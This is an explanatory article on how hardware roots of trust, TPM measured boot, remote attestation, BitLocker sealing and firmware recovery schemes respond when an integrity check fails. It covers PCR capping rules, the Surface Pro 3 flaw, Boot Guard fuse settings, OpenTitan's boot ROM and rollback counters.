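# Fail-open and fail-closed behaviour in hardware roots of trust and remote attestation

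## What a root of trust checks, and what can happen when a check fails

A hardware root of trust is a small, protected part of a computer, either a separate chip or a walled-off block inside a larger one, that the machine relies on to keep a trustworthy record of what software it runs. In remote attestation, the machine sends a signed report of those records to a party that cannot inspect the machine directly. Together they let a bank, for example, refuse to transact with a server whose software it does not recognise. The records can be wrong or missing, so a designer has to decide in advance what the machine does in either case.

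Consider a security chip in a server that has just received power. Its first task is to compute a fingerprint of the server's firmware, the low-level software that starts everything else. The read from flash memory times out, and the chip has no usable fingerprint. It could now:

- start the firmware anyway and report nothing unusual
- start it, but give up the ability to vouch for the machine
- start it with some functions switched off
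- fetch a known-good copy of the firmware and try again
- stop
- erase the keys it holds, on the theory that someone is attacking it

A worn memory cell can cause the same read failure as someone interfering with the wiring, and the chip cannot distinguish the two from the failure alone. A response that works well for a worn cell may therefore be a very poor one if someone is tampering with the device.

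### Measuring a machine as it starts

The fingerprint, called a measurement, is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration that the machine records before that code runs. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and flipping one bit of the input gives a very different value. So a measurement can show that firmware differs from the expected version, but not how or by how much.

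A root of trust is the component that takes the first measurement. Everyone assumes it behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it checks it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), a specification from the industry consortium that sets standards in this area, states that people trust such a component "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". According to the specification, a root of trust also cannot create meaningful evidence about itself, so outsiders have to rely on an endorsement, a signed statement from somebody such as the manufacturer.

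Roots of trust use hardware because software can't reliably check itself. Osborn and Challener, in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, point out that malware can run at the same privilege level as the antivirus program meant to catch it. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, write that reliable attestation seems hopeless without hardware support, since a compromised operating system could send a remote party the same report as an uncompromised one.

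The usual hardware root of trust in PCs and servers is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), originally a separate device and now increasingly part of the processor. It stores signing keys and has registers for measurements. Two vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference code became public in 2026. The Trusted Computing Group (2026) advises administrators that attestation can help prove that a patch reached a machine, but that they need extra caution when the patch repairs the TPM. In that case, attestation relies on the same TPM whose reliability is in doubt.

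Measurement proceeds in a chain from the root. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a device with three stages in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the general model of attestation that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader then measures the operating-system kernel. Each stage measures the next before starting it, so a malicious bootloader does not supply its own measurement.

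How the machine uses the measurement is a separate choice. In verified boot, each stage runs only if the stage before it accepts its signature or hash. In measured boot, the machine records each stage and runs it regardless. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, a module that hashes selected files when a program reads or executes them, can use the same hash for recording or refusal, depending on its configuration. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, the module can add the hash to a TPM register, and it can also raise an error if the hash differs from the required one.

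### Why a recorded measurement stays recorded

A TPM register of this kind does not accept an ordinary write. Software can only *extend* it, and the TPM then computes

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Say the register holds R₀ after power-on. The firmware measures the bootloader and gets m₁; the bootloader measures the kernel and gets m₂. Two steps follow:

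R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ m₁)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)

Suppose the bootloader is malicious. By the time it runs, the register already holds R₁. A clean bootloader would have produced a different value, C₁, and the register would have held C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ m₂) after the kernel was measured. To pass as clean, the malicious bootloader must make the register hold C₂. It can extend the register with any value x, but it needs H(R₁ ‖ x) to equal C₂, which means finding a second input with the same hash as C₁ ‖ m₂. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that with a sound modern hash function. Extending the register more times doesn't help, because the last extension must still produce C₂.

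The only remaining option is a reset. Some TPM registers reset only when the platform loses power. The machine then boots from the beginning, and the firmware measures the bootloader again.

The arithmetic protects only the measurements that reach the register. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM does not actively collect measurements, so another component has to send them to it. If that component crashes or skips a step, the register preserves the incomplete history as securely as it would a complete one.

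### Who checks, and who acts

RFC 9334 divides remote attestation among three main roles. The attester is the device that reports on itself. The verifier is the party or service that checks the report against expected values. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for example by releasing a decryption key or admitting the device to a network. One company can hold several of these roles, and the verifier and relying party may even share a machine. A typical exchange runs as follows:

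1. The verifier sends the device a nonce, an unpredictable number for this one exchange.
2. The device signs its measurements together with the nonce and sends them back.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with expected values, usually from the manufacturer, and issues a signed result.
4. The relying party applies its own policy to the result and decides what to allow.

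The nonce prevents the device from replaying an old report. It establishes only that the device signed the current report after the verifier sent the nonce. The measurements in the report may be much older, because a device can take them at boot, store them, and sign them weeks later. An attacker who got in after startup may not show up in them.

Repeating the measurement helps catch later changes. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the interval between attestations determines how long a change can go unnoticed, and that shorter intervals require more computation. Practice is still developing. The American research organisation MITRE added an attestation interval policy to its public-review draft, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), only in the March version.

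The effect of a verifier outage depends partly on the route that the messages take. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the device gets a result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties itself. The device may keep a copy, which it can reuse during a short outage if relying parties still accept the result's age. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, so the relying party can't get a new result until the verifier comes back.

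Some designs need no outside verifier. In implicit attestation, the device holds a key that its hardware makes usable only when the measured state is correct. Decrypting a file or signing a message with that key therefore proves that the state is correct. If the check fails, the key does not work, and there is no verifier that could grant an exception.

### A wrong value, a failed measurement, and silence

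"The check failed" can describe three quite different events.

A mismatch is a measurement that the device took correctly but that differs from the expected value. Both tampering and routine maintenance cause mismatches. The Trusted Computing Group's framework acknowledges that a device may not pass until its reference values are updated. If an administrator patches a server on Tuesday and the verifier's list isn't updated until Thursday, the server fails for two days because its software is newer than the list. The framework also mentions a plug-in storage device that nobody anticipated. Thomas and colleagues make a related criticism of designs that reduce the whole system to one opaque value, which becomes unmanageable as people update individual components.

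A measurement error is a failure to take, store or report a measurement. It leaves either no value to compare with the expected one or a value that no one should use. The server chip whose flash read timed out had a measurement error.

If no report arrives, the device may be off or broken, someone may have cut its network connection, or the verifier may be down while the device is healthy. RFC 9334 lists an unreachable verifier as one way attestation can fail, along with a verifier that does not approve the evidence and a relying party whose own policy rejects the result.

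Standards can express most of this distinction. RFC 9711, the IETF's specification for attestation tokens, defines a field for reporting how measurements compared with their expected values. It has four settings: success, failure, not run, and absent. "Failure" means that the comparison finished and the values differed. "Not run" covers error conditions, such as running out of memory. "Absent" means that a particular measurement was not available for comparison. A relying party can therefore treat a mismatch more harshly than a memory shortage, provided that the device or verifier fills in the field. The field cannot report that a device sent nothing, so the recipient has to infer this from a timeout, and someone has to choose how long that should be. Many designs add a grace period, which allows some further time or use after a failed check or an expired licence.

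### Fault or attack

It would be convenient if devices could be lenient with faults and strict with attacks. Often they cannot tell which is which.

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was an accident or an attack. One corrupted bit and a wholesale malicious replacement both produce a hash unrelated to the expected one, so the difference between the hashes gives no information about what changed. Diagnosing the cause requires software, but the device's software has just failed the check. Physical sensing helps only somewhat. Birkholz and colleagues list protection against power and clock glitching and against fault injection (deliberately disturbing a chip so that it makes errors) among the measures for highly protected systems. But power supplies also sag on their own, so detecting a dip in voltage doesn't establish that someone caused it.

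A verifier may be better placed than the device to work out why a check failed, because it receives results from many machines and the device has only its own. If ten thousand machines report the same mismatch the morning after a firmware release, the release is the likely cause. A single mismatch, on a machine in a locked room, warrants an inspection in person.

If a device keeps running after anything that looks like a fault, an attacker has a reason to disguise an attack as a fault. But an attacker who can cause an anomaly can disable a device that shuts down at the first one, without having to defeat the measurements. Neither policy is safe against every attacker, so the choice depends on how often each kind of event occurs and how much harm each mistake does.

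Thomas and colleagues model attestation as a game that the adversary wins if the appraiser accepts a corrupted system. An attestation system that never accepts anything always wins this game, as they observe, but it is useless, so strictness alone is not the goal.

### What the device can do next

The server chip's six options differ in how much of the machine keeps working and in whether anyone can still trust its reports.

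| Response | Does the machine keep computing? | Can it still attest? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue silently | Yes | Yes, though the report may mislead |
| Continue with attestation disabled | Yes | No |
| Run with reduced function | In part | Depends on what stays on |
| Recover | After the repair | After the repair, if the restored version is an accepted one |
| Halt | No | No |
| Erase keys | Depends on which keys | No, if the attestation key is among them |

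If a device continues silently after a failed check, work goes on but the relying party has a false belief about the device's state. A device with attestation disabled also keeps working, but it can no longer produce an attestation that a verifier will accept. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, has a state like this. Recovery means restoring firmware or data to an authorised state after the device detects corruption. It requires a good copy stored where the corruption did not reach, and that copy must also pass a check.

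Erasing keys is the most drastic response to a failed check. It is one of a range of tamper responses, the actions a device takes when it detects physical or logical interference, which can be as mild as writing a log entry. A halted device may be able to start again later, but it can't restore erased keys on its own, so a false alarm can mean returning the device to the manufacturer or permanently losing the data the keys protected.

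### Open or closed for which function

Security engineers usually call a system fail-open if the protected function continues after a failed check, and fail-closed if the system refuses that function until someone resolves the fault. The terms have little meaning unless the function is specified.

If the server chip in the earlier example boots with attestation disabled, the server still handles requests as usual, so it has failed open for computing. It has failed closed for attestation, because no verifier will accept anything from it. Engineers could correctly call this machine either "fail-open" or "fail-closed", and a buyer who hears "fail-closed" may wrongly expect the server to stop.

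How much the fail-closed part of this response matters depends on what relies on attestation. If nobody asks the server to attest, disabling attestation changes nothing. If the server's disk key works only in the correct measured state, the server may boot but be unable to read its data, which for its users is the same as a halt. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* makes the general point that the verifier needs privileges to grant or withhold. If the verifier only logs attestations and nobody reads the logs, the attestations have no effect on security.

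### Two failure policies, often in different hands

The chip's designer decides what the device does after a failed check, but someone else, perhaps a cloud customer or a bank, decides what the relying party does, and the two decisions need not agree.

Under RFC 9334, the relying party by default does not accept a device as compliant until it has an authentic result that satisfies its policy. This default is fail-closed, and it covers silence and measurement errors as well as mismatches, because none of them produces a satisfactory result. The consequences can still be mild. The document mentions reduced access, removal from service, and flagging a machine for repair. The Trusted Computing Group's framework offers a similar range, from denying access to making an entry in an audit log, but leaves the exact action out of scope. The group's companion volume on deployment, *TCG Attestation Framework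 Part 2* (2026), was still a public-review draft in March 2026 and warned against designing products from it.

A device's response to a failed check and a relying party's policy can combine in ways that neither side quite planned. If the device continues to boot and the relying party withholds the key, the machine runs but cannot access the sensitive data. That is often a good outcome, since someone can log in and repair it. If the relying party instead treats a missing report as probably fine, the same device gives no protection, and its owner may still believe that it does. A device that halts on every error stops work that the relying party might have allowed. Relying parties can also disagree about the same device. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes common elements for attestation results, so that a relying party dealing with many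 kinds of devices and verifiers can at least apply one consistent policy to them.

The relying party may be inside the device itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in a protected environment, such as a TPM, that forces a reboot when the timer stops receiving regular, fresh results about the machine's health. This is meant to free machines from malware that blocks restarts to hold a fleet to ransom. But if the results come from a verifier elsewhere on the network, a long enough outage there would also reboot healthy machines.

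## PCs with a TPM, when the firmware cannot record a measurement

A TPM cannot stop a PC from starting. It only stores and signs the measurements it receives, and the boot continues whatever their values are. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to open-source PC firmware, explains that the platform firmware sends these measurements to the TPM.

The firmware has to handle a failed measurement, even though the firmware itself may well be the part that failed. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Version 1.06 Revision 52* (December 2023) sets the rules for this. In most cases, they let the PC boot but try to prevent it from passing attestation afterwards.

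### What the firmware writes, and where

The TPM's measurement registers are called platform configuration registers (PCRs). The profile reserves PCRs 0 to 7 for the firmware and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system. PCR 0 covers the firmware's own code, and PCR 4 covers the boot manager, the program that loads the operating system. PCR 7 covers the policy for Secure Boot, the form of verified boot that PCs use, including the certificates that determine whose signatures the firmware accepts.

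Each time the firmware extends a PCR, it also records what it measured in an event log. The log itself is unprotected, so a verifier checks it by recalculating the PCR values from its entries and comparing them with the signed values. If they match, the verifier can rely on the log and use it to see which component changed.

Just before the operating system takes over, the firmware extends a separator into each of PCRs 0 to 7. The log records this as event type EV_SEPARATOR (0x00000004), normally with the value 0x00000000 or 0xFFFFFFFF. The separator marks where the firmware's control ended. It also lets the firmware keep a secret from the operating system. If the TPM releases the secret only for the PCR value from before the separator, nothing that runs later can obtain it until the next reset.

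### An error value in every register

If a fault in the firmware prevents it from measuring its early code or its built-in drivers, the firmware must *cap* PCRs 0 to 7 by extending the hash of the value 00000001 into each of them. The event type is again EV_SEPARATOR, but a normal boot never uses 00000001, so a verifier can distinguish the error from an ordinary handover. The manufacturer may use the rest of the log entry to describe what went wrong.

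All eight registers get the error value even if only the measurement for PCR 0 failed, because the unmeasured code goes on to measure everything after it. If nobody knows what that code was, its measurements of the drivers and the boot manager can't be trusted.

The effect is easiest to see in PCR 0. Call its value after power-on Z, the measurement of the good firmware m, and the hash of the normal separator n. A good boot ends with

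G = H(H(Z ‖ m) ‖ n)

and G is the value that the verifier expects. Now the firmware's read from flash memory times out, and there is no m.

Under the rule, the firmware extends PCR 0 with e, the hash of 00000001, so PCR 0 holds H(Z ‖ e). Software that starts later cannot reach G by extending the register further. The PC still boots, but a verifier that expects G will reject it until it resets and measures its firmware successfully.

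Without the rule, PCR 0 still holds its empty value, Z. Anyone with a copy of the good firmware can compute m and n, so later software could supply both values and bring PCR 0 to G. The TPM would then sign G just as it does after a good boot. Leaving PCR 0 empty is therefore worse than leaving a wrong value in it.

If the firmware fails to record m but continues to the normal separator, the register ends at H(Z ‖ n), which doesn't match G either. But drivers and other code may run between the fault and the separator, and they can extend the register during that time. Extending the register with the error value closes it as soon as the firmware notices the fault. The error value also identifies the event as a measurement error, whereas H(Z ‖ n) would only show a mismatch.

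### When the firmware cannot write the error value either

All this assumes that the firmware notices the fault and can still reach the TPM. If it cannot cap the registers, the profile recommends that it notify the PC's administrator and user and then take one of these steps:

- make the TPM inaccessible in hardware until the next power cycle
- reboot the PC
- disable the PC
- do something of the manufacturer's own that is equivalent

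This is a "should", which in standards allows exceptions for good reasons, while capping is a "must". The weaker wording therefore applies to the more serious fault, and a manufacturer with a good reason could arguably let a PC with that fault continue booting and still claim to comply.

The profile is stricter about a TPM that the firmware cannot start, because later code might start it and record false measurements. A PC may run without a TPM, but it should not run with one that later code could be the first to use. If the TPM has entered its own failure mode, it rejects most commands, so the PC may continue. Otherwise the firmware cuts off access to the TPM in hardware or, if the PC has no means of doing that, disables or reboots the PC. If the owner turns measurement off, the firmware has to disable the TPM as well.

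### The Surface Pro 3 and its unfilled bank

A TPM can keep several parallel sets of PCRs, called banks, one for each hash function it has enabled. Firmware must extend its measurements into every bank. If the firmware doesn't support one of the enabled hash functions, the profile allows two options. The firmware can inform the user and disable the unsupported bank, or it can send the data to the TPM for hashing. The Trusted Computing Group doesn't expect anyone to use the second option because it slows the boot so much.

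A bank that firmware neither fills nor disables has the same problem as PCR 0 in the example without the rule. In October 2021, Microsoft (2021) disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2021-42299, in its Surface Pro 3 tablet. Packet Storm's *CVE-2021-42299* reports that the firmware filled only one of two enabled banks. An affected device could therefore pass a health check it should have failed.

The Hacker News credits the discovery to Chris Fenner, a Google engineer who is also listed as a contributor to the 2023 profile. The Surface Pro 4, the Surface Book and more recent Surface devices do not have the flaw, but other manufacturers' machines with a similar BIOS might. There was no fix, and a bulletin from Australia's computer emergency response team, AusCERT, *Microsoft Surface Pro 3 Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021), relays Microsoft's advice to keep control of the device and prevent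 unauthorised physical access.

That advice is for the tablet's owner. A company that relies on attestation from a remote Surface Pro 3 can't see who has access to the tablet, so its practical remedy is to stop accepting attestations from that model.

The error value would not have helped much here, because firmware can cap the registers when it detects that a measurement failed, but leaving out a whole bank need not produce any error. Somebody has to find the omission by testing. In June 2024 McDowell (2024) proposed adding a check to an open-source suite of firmware tests that the separators for PCRs 0 to 7 appear in the event log. That check is useful, but it examines the log rather than reading every bank.

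### Disk keys that depend on the registers

The PCRs also support implicit attestation, which needs no remote verifier. A program can *seal* a secret to chosen PCRs, and the TPM will release it only if those PCRs hold the values the program specified. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can protect its key this way. If someone changes the boot software to get at the data, the PCR values change and the TPM withholds the key, so the PC fails closed for the data on its disk.

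Sealing tolerates much less change than attestation does. A verifier can read the event log, find that only the boot manager changed, and check the new version against the manufacturer's signed list of expected values. The TPM uses only the PCR contents when it unseals a secret, so even an official update can make unsealing fail.

The choice of registers therefore largely determines which changes stop a disk from unlocking. PCR 4 contains a measurement of the boot manager, so the TPM won't release a disk key sealed to PCR 4 after any change to that program. PCR 7 records the certificate that the firmware used to validate the boot manager. A new version signed under the same certificate leaves PCR 7 unchanged, and the disk still unlocks. The Trusted Computing Group spread its measurements over several registers to support sealing, and notes that attestation alone would need only a few.

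The same measurements in a different order also give a different final value, so the profile warns firmware developers not to change the order by accident.

### When Microsoft's own updates triggered recovery

If the TPM does not unseal the BitLocker key, Windows shows a recovery screen and waits for a 48-digit recovery key. BitLocker requires the recovery key after changes to hardware, firmware or boot configuration that could indicate a threat (Petri, *October 2025 Updates May Trigger Unexpected BitLocker Recovery on Windows Devices*, 2025). Microsoft's monthly updates have triggered recovery several times since 2024.

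After the security updates of 9 July 2024, some PCs started into the BitLocker recovery screen. Microsoft acknowledged in *July 25, 2024—KB5040527 (OS Builds 22621.3958 and 22631.3958) Preview* (2024) that the screen "does not commonly appear after a Windows update", and that PCs with Device Encryption turned on were more likely to show it. The issue affected Windows 10 and 11 and several server editions going back to Windows Server 2008, according to Windows Central's *Latest Windows 11 bug will have you scrambling* (2024). Microsoft fixed it with the updates of 13 August, according to Neowin's *Microsoft fixed the problem with Windows booting into BitLocker recovery* (2024).

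The updates of 14 October 2025 also triggered BitLocker recovery on Windows 10 and two versions of Windows 11. Users had to enter the recovery key once, and Red Hot Cyber reported that Microsoft had not specified the exact cause. According to heise online's *Windows: October Security Updates Can Trigger Bitlocker Recovery* (2025), Microsoft put its notice in an admin centre that only paying administrators could open. Home users therefore had to rely on the press to find out whether the cause was a bad update or an intruder.

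The circumstances in April 2026 are clearer and involve Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates, the older of which start to expire that year. Microsoft (2025) planned to deliver replacements, issued in 2023, through Windows Update up to June 2026, and expected that most users would not need to act. But PCR 7 records the certificate used to verify the boot manager. When a PC moves to a boot manager signed under the 2023 certificate, PCR 7's value changes, and a disk key sealed to the old value stays locked.

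Most PCs apparently did not show a recovery prompt. Microsoft gave narrow conditions for the April fault, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 KB5083769 & KB5082052 Incorrectly Trigger BitLocker Recovery Prompts*. BitLocker had to be on, with a group policy that explicitly included PCR 7. The fault was more likely if Windows also reported that binding to PCR 7 was "Not Possible", and if the PC was eligible for the 2023 certificate but had not yet switched to the new boot manager. On such a PC, an administrator's policy had made the disk key depend on a register that Windows listed as unsuitable. This configuration is mostly found on company PCs.

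Microsoft fixed the fault in May, at first only for Windows 11, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft fixes annoying BitLocker lockout* (2026). In June, a Windows 10 update triggered the BitLocker recovery key prompt under the same conditions. Windows Report's *Windows 10 KB5094127 May Trigger BitLocker Recovery Key Prompt* reports that Microsoft expected the prompt to appear only once per PC.

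*BitLocker Prompt Issue After June Patch KB5094126* (2026), an account written for administrators, describes HP EliteDesk 800 G6 desktops that repeatedly prompted for the BitLocker recovery key after the June update. The Secure Boot update had not fully applied on them, and a newer BIOS from HP resolved the issue. The account covers only one model and gives little idea of how common the fault was.

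The certificates don't explain every incident. Nobody has tied the prompts of July 2024 or October 2025 to them, and the 14 July 2026 version of Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) lists mainly failed key updates on virtual machines and no BitLocker prompts. Microsoft said the April fault affected a "small number" of devices, which is too vague to turn into a false-alarm rate. Even a very low rate could mean many locked PCs, given how many run Windows.

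### Who holds the recovery key

The recovery key is an authorised way to unlock the disk when the system fails closed, whatever the PCRs contain. It lets users regain access after a false alarm, but the data is only as safe as the place where the key is kept.

A home PC's BitLocker recovery key is usually stored in the owner's Microsoft account. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 no longer triggers BitLocker recovery screen* (2026) reports that a clean installation of Windows 11 turns BitLocker on automatically, and that most users don't know it. Many people therefore first encounter a fail-closed system when it locks them out. The article also says that keys are "always synced" to the Microsoft account, which seems too strong. Petri warned during the October 2025 incident that users without their recovery keys risked losing data, and on a company PC the IT department may hold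 the key.

Each way of storing the recovery key has a different weakness. If the key is in an online account, a locked-out owner can retrieve it from a phone, but anyone else who gets into the account and has the PC can use the key to read the disk. Keeping the only copy on paper avoids that risk, but if the paper is lost, a faulty update can make the data as unrecoverable as a failed drive would. A company's help desk can give out keys quickly after a bad update, but it must be able to tell employees from impostors on the phone.

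Whoever holds the 48-digit recovery key also has to decide whether to use it. Typing it in is the right response to a faulty update, but after an attack on the boot software it unlocks the disk for the altered software. A person looking at the recovery screen usually can't tell which has happened. Every false alarm takes time, because someone has to find the key, and it also weakens the protection against real tampering by making people readier to type the key without checking.

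Administrators who expect a change can avoid the prompt by suspending BitLocker. The account of the HP desktops recommends doing this during the repair, if necessary, and turning BitLocker back on afterwards. During the suspension, the disk deliberately fails open, unlocking without the register check. That is reasonable for an hour of maintenance on a PC in a locked office, but somebody has to remember to end the suspension.

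### A server that waits for someone to intervene

Unclean resets pose a similar problem on servers. VMware describes a protection in ESXi 7.0, its software for running virtual machines, that works with Intel's trusted-launch technology, TXT. ESXi sets a flag in the TPM while there are secrets to protect. If the server resets abruptly, the flag is still set at the next boot. An attacker may have forced the reset to read secrets left in memory, or the server may have crashed.

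Intel's preferred response is the same for an attack or a crash. The BIOS has the memory cleared before anything else can read it, then removes the error and boots normally, including trusted launch. This erases any secrets an attacker could have read and lets a server that only crashed recover without anyone's help.

Some BIOS implementations instead respond to the error by stopping the boot until a person either performs a cold reset, which restores trusted launch, or continues without it. An ordinary crash at night can then keep a server down until someone attends to it, even though the BIOS could have cleared the memory itself.

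## Servers that repair their own firmware

Clearing the memory and rebooting is enough for a server that has only crashed. If the firmware in its flash memory is damaged, the server fails the same check at every restart. It can either halt until a technician arrives or boot anyway and run unapproved code. Recovery avoids both outcomes by replacing the damaged firmware with a good copy before the server boots.

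Recovery also makes it less urgent to find out why the check failed. The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* lists malicious activity, badly written code, power failures and alpha particles among the causes of corruption. A fresh copy of the firmware repairs the damage in each case, but it does not fix a worn flash chip or the vulnerability that let an attacker in, so the corruption may come back.

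### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST released the final version in May 2018 as Special Publication 800-193. According to Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), it describes how to protect a platform against unauthorised changes, detect the changes that still occur, and recover from attacks "rapidly and securely". The draft explains the three principles as follows:

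- Protection keeps firmware and critical data intact, mainly by letting a device accept only updates with a valid signature.
- Detection finds corrupted firmware or data, ideally before the device uses it.
- Recovery restores them to an authorised state.

Critical data means settings that must be valid for the device to start and stay secure, such as the boot order or the Secure Boot configuration.

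The draft also defines three levels that a platform can reach. A Protected platform guards its firmware but may be unable to repair it. If one of its devices detects corruption, the device can alert an administrator, stop the machine from booting, or both. A Recoverable platform can detect corruption and repair it, and a Resilient platform meets all the guidelines. *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* (2023), a summary of the published guidelines by the firmware company AMI, describes the same levels.

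A platform reaches a given level only if every device it needs to operate also reaches that level. A server has many small computers, including the controllers of its disks and network cards, and losing one can make the whole machine inoperable. Devices that can't repair themselves may rely on another device in the server, which must then meet the guidelines itself.

### Who may start a repair

The draft largely leaves the manufacturer and the owner to decide how a repair starts. It says the "platform administrator should be able to initiate recovery of mutable code", meaning firmware that updates can change. A device may also start a repair without telling anyone, or ask for approval first.

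An administrator can prove their authority remotely with credentials. If there is no such administrator, the draft lets a person at the machine give permission, for example with a dedicated button or a jumper on the circuit board. A command from a remote console doesn't count as physical presence, since malware could send the same command.

*Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, guidance from the chip maker Microchip, refers readers to the NIST guidelines but is stricter, allowing only authorised personnel to start recovery. That rule is sensible for a single industrial controller, but if an attack corrupts ten thousand servers overnight, waiting for a person to approve each repair could take days. NIST's draft notes that automatic recovery is faster at that scale. Manual recovery gives the administrator time to collect evidence and decide what to do next.

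The draft has stricter requirements for the recovery image, the copy that the device restores. A locally stored image "shall be protected from unauthorized modification", and only an authenticated update or a person physically at the machine may replace it. An attack that corrupts the running firmware must not by itself make the device unrecoverable. To achieve this, the draft recommends, but does not require, protecting the recovery image separately.

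### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a server has firmware version 7 in its active flash memory and a backup of version 6 in a protected region. Its policy forbids anything older than version 5. An attacker has altered a few bytes of version 7, and the server restarts. A separate root-of-trust chip controls access to the flash memory and can keep the main processor from starting. The repair could go like this:

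1. The chip checks the signature on the active firmware, and the check fails.
2. It holds the processor in reset, so that none of the altered code runs.
3. It verifies the signature on the backup, using a public key that the altered firmware could not change.
4. It reads the backup's version number, 6, and compares it with the minimum, 5.
5. It copies the backup over the active firmware.
6. It logs the repair and notifies an administrator.
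7. It checks the restored firmware and releases the processor.

The chip authenticates the backup before copying it because a bad copy would overwrite the only other firmware on the board. A power cut during the copy is also dangerous. Winbond's *NIST SP800-193 Resiliency* describes a flash chip that avoids this problem during updates by writing the complete new image to a spare area, checking it, and then swapping the two areas.

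Overwriting the altered firmware destroys evidence of how the attacker changed it. NIST's draft therefore recommends keeping the attacked image where practical, and Microchip's *Assets* adds that the device should prevent anyone from running or modifying that image until someone has found the cause. In *Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR)*, a tutorial on one family of root-of-trust chips, the device raises an alert before restoring the firmware, which leaves a record even if the restoration fails.

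A bad update can lead to much the same repair, even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Seamless crisis prevention and recovery* requires new firmware to pass an integrity check after installation. If the check fails, the device must return to the last known good version and report an error code.

The server in the example now runs version 6, so PCR 0 has changed. The server may therefore fail attestation or be unable to unseal its disk key, as it might after an update. Caliptra's design separates restoring firmware from attesting to it.

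### Three responses in Intel Boot Guard

Many servers and PCs have no separate chip to repair their firmware, so their manufacturers have to choose whether the machine halts or continues booting when the firmware fails verification. Intel's Boot Guard, a form of verified boot for the earliest firmware, offers both options.

The processor begins by checking a small module that Intel has signed. If that check fails, the processor signals a shutdown, according to *Intel® Boot Guard*, a guide for firmware developers. The module then checks the initial boot block, which is the first part of the manufacturer's own firmware. A two-bit setting determines what happens if the boot block fails:

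| Setting | Response |
|---|---|
| 00 | Do nothing, so the boot continues |
| 01 | Shut down after a delay, such as 1 or 30 minutes |
| 11 | Shut down at once |

The manufacturer stores this choice in chipset fuses that it can program only once. If it chooses immediate shutdown and that causes trouble, it can't relax the policy later.

A manufacturer's mistake can cause this kind of trouble. 3mdeb's *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025) reports that the fuses on some motherboards held a hash that did not match the company's production signing key. A technician with an external programmer can rewrite the flash chip on such a board, but not the fuses, so Boot Guard still rejects production firmware. Owners have to replace the motherboard before they can install updates again. With the setting at 00, the board could have booted the new firmware despite the mismatch.

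The same thing can happen to developers. *Firmware Signing Key Conflict (v19.0.0+)*, a support page from the AI chip maker Tenstorrent, warns that a production bootloader will permanently reject firmware with a local development signature. Some owners also want to install their own firmware. 3mdeb's *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025) cautions that some security measures make a device harder or impossible to recover in practice, and calls for due consideration before adopting them.

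The lenient setting still has some security value if the machine also uses measured boot. One of Intel's standard profiles combines verified and measured boot with the "do nothing" response. The machine starts even if verification fails, and a verifier can later reject its measurements. A company that attests its servers may well prefer this, but on a home PC that nobody attests, the failed check has no consequence.

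The thirty-minute delay before shutdown is useful mainly for accidental faults, when it could give an administrator time to read an error message or save some work. If an attacker has altered the firmware, that firmware also runs during the delay, with more privilege than the operating system and plenty of time to copy keys off the machine.

Whichever setting is used, Boot Guard checks only the initial boot block, which then has to check the rest of the firmware. If the boot block skips that step, corrupted firmware later in the boot process can still run, even when Boot Guard is set to shut the machine down immediately after a failed check.

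### OpenTitan's boot ROM

OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip design, fails closed when its own firmware does not validate. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, permanent code in the chip verifies the next boot stage's signature, code boundaries and anti-rollback parameters. If validation fails, the chip begins to shut down. It prints an error code, redacted according to a preset policy, and triggers a hardware alert. If the alert fails to stop the chip, the boot code disables the cryptographic blocks, cuts off access to flash memory, scrambles the working memory, and waits for a watchdog timer to reset the chip.

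A PC that boots unapproved firmware may still fail attestation later. But unapproved code on OpenTitan could undermine everything that relies on it, because OpenTitan is the component that other parts of a system would trust.

Shutting down does not repair the firmware, so the same image fails the same check after the reset. The specification provides for a second copy, and the boot policy states which side of the flash memory to boot and which is the fallback. Someone with physical access can also rescue a chip with bad firmware by setting pins on the chip to select a bootstrap mode, unless the manufacturer has permanently disabled that mode.

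### An old image with a valid signature

A manufacturer's signature on an old firmware image remains valid after researchers find a serious flaw in that image. If a device checks only signatures, an attacker can carry out a rollback attack by making the device restore the old image and then exploiting the flaw.

Recovery is especially exposed to rollback because its normal function is to return the system to an earlier state. *Firmware Resiliency* (Yao and Zimmer, 2020) describes recovery as a variant of the update process that "updates the system to an old state". The backup may also be very old. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware during its lifetime.

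The countermeasure is a version counter that can only go up. The device accepts an image with version number v only if

signature valid and v ≥ c

where c is the counter. The version number sits inside the signed part of the image, so changing it invalidates the signature. With c = 5, the server in the example accepts its backup of version 6 and rejects version 4. Some update systems use a stricter rule, such as Winbond's requirement that a new image be newer than the installed one. A recovery system can't use that rule, since it would reject every older backup.

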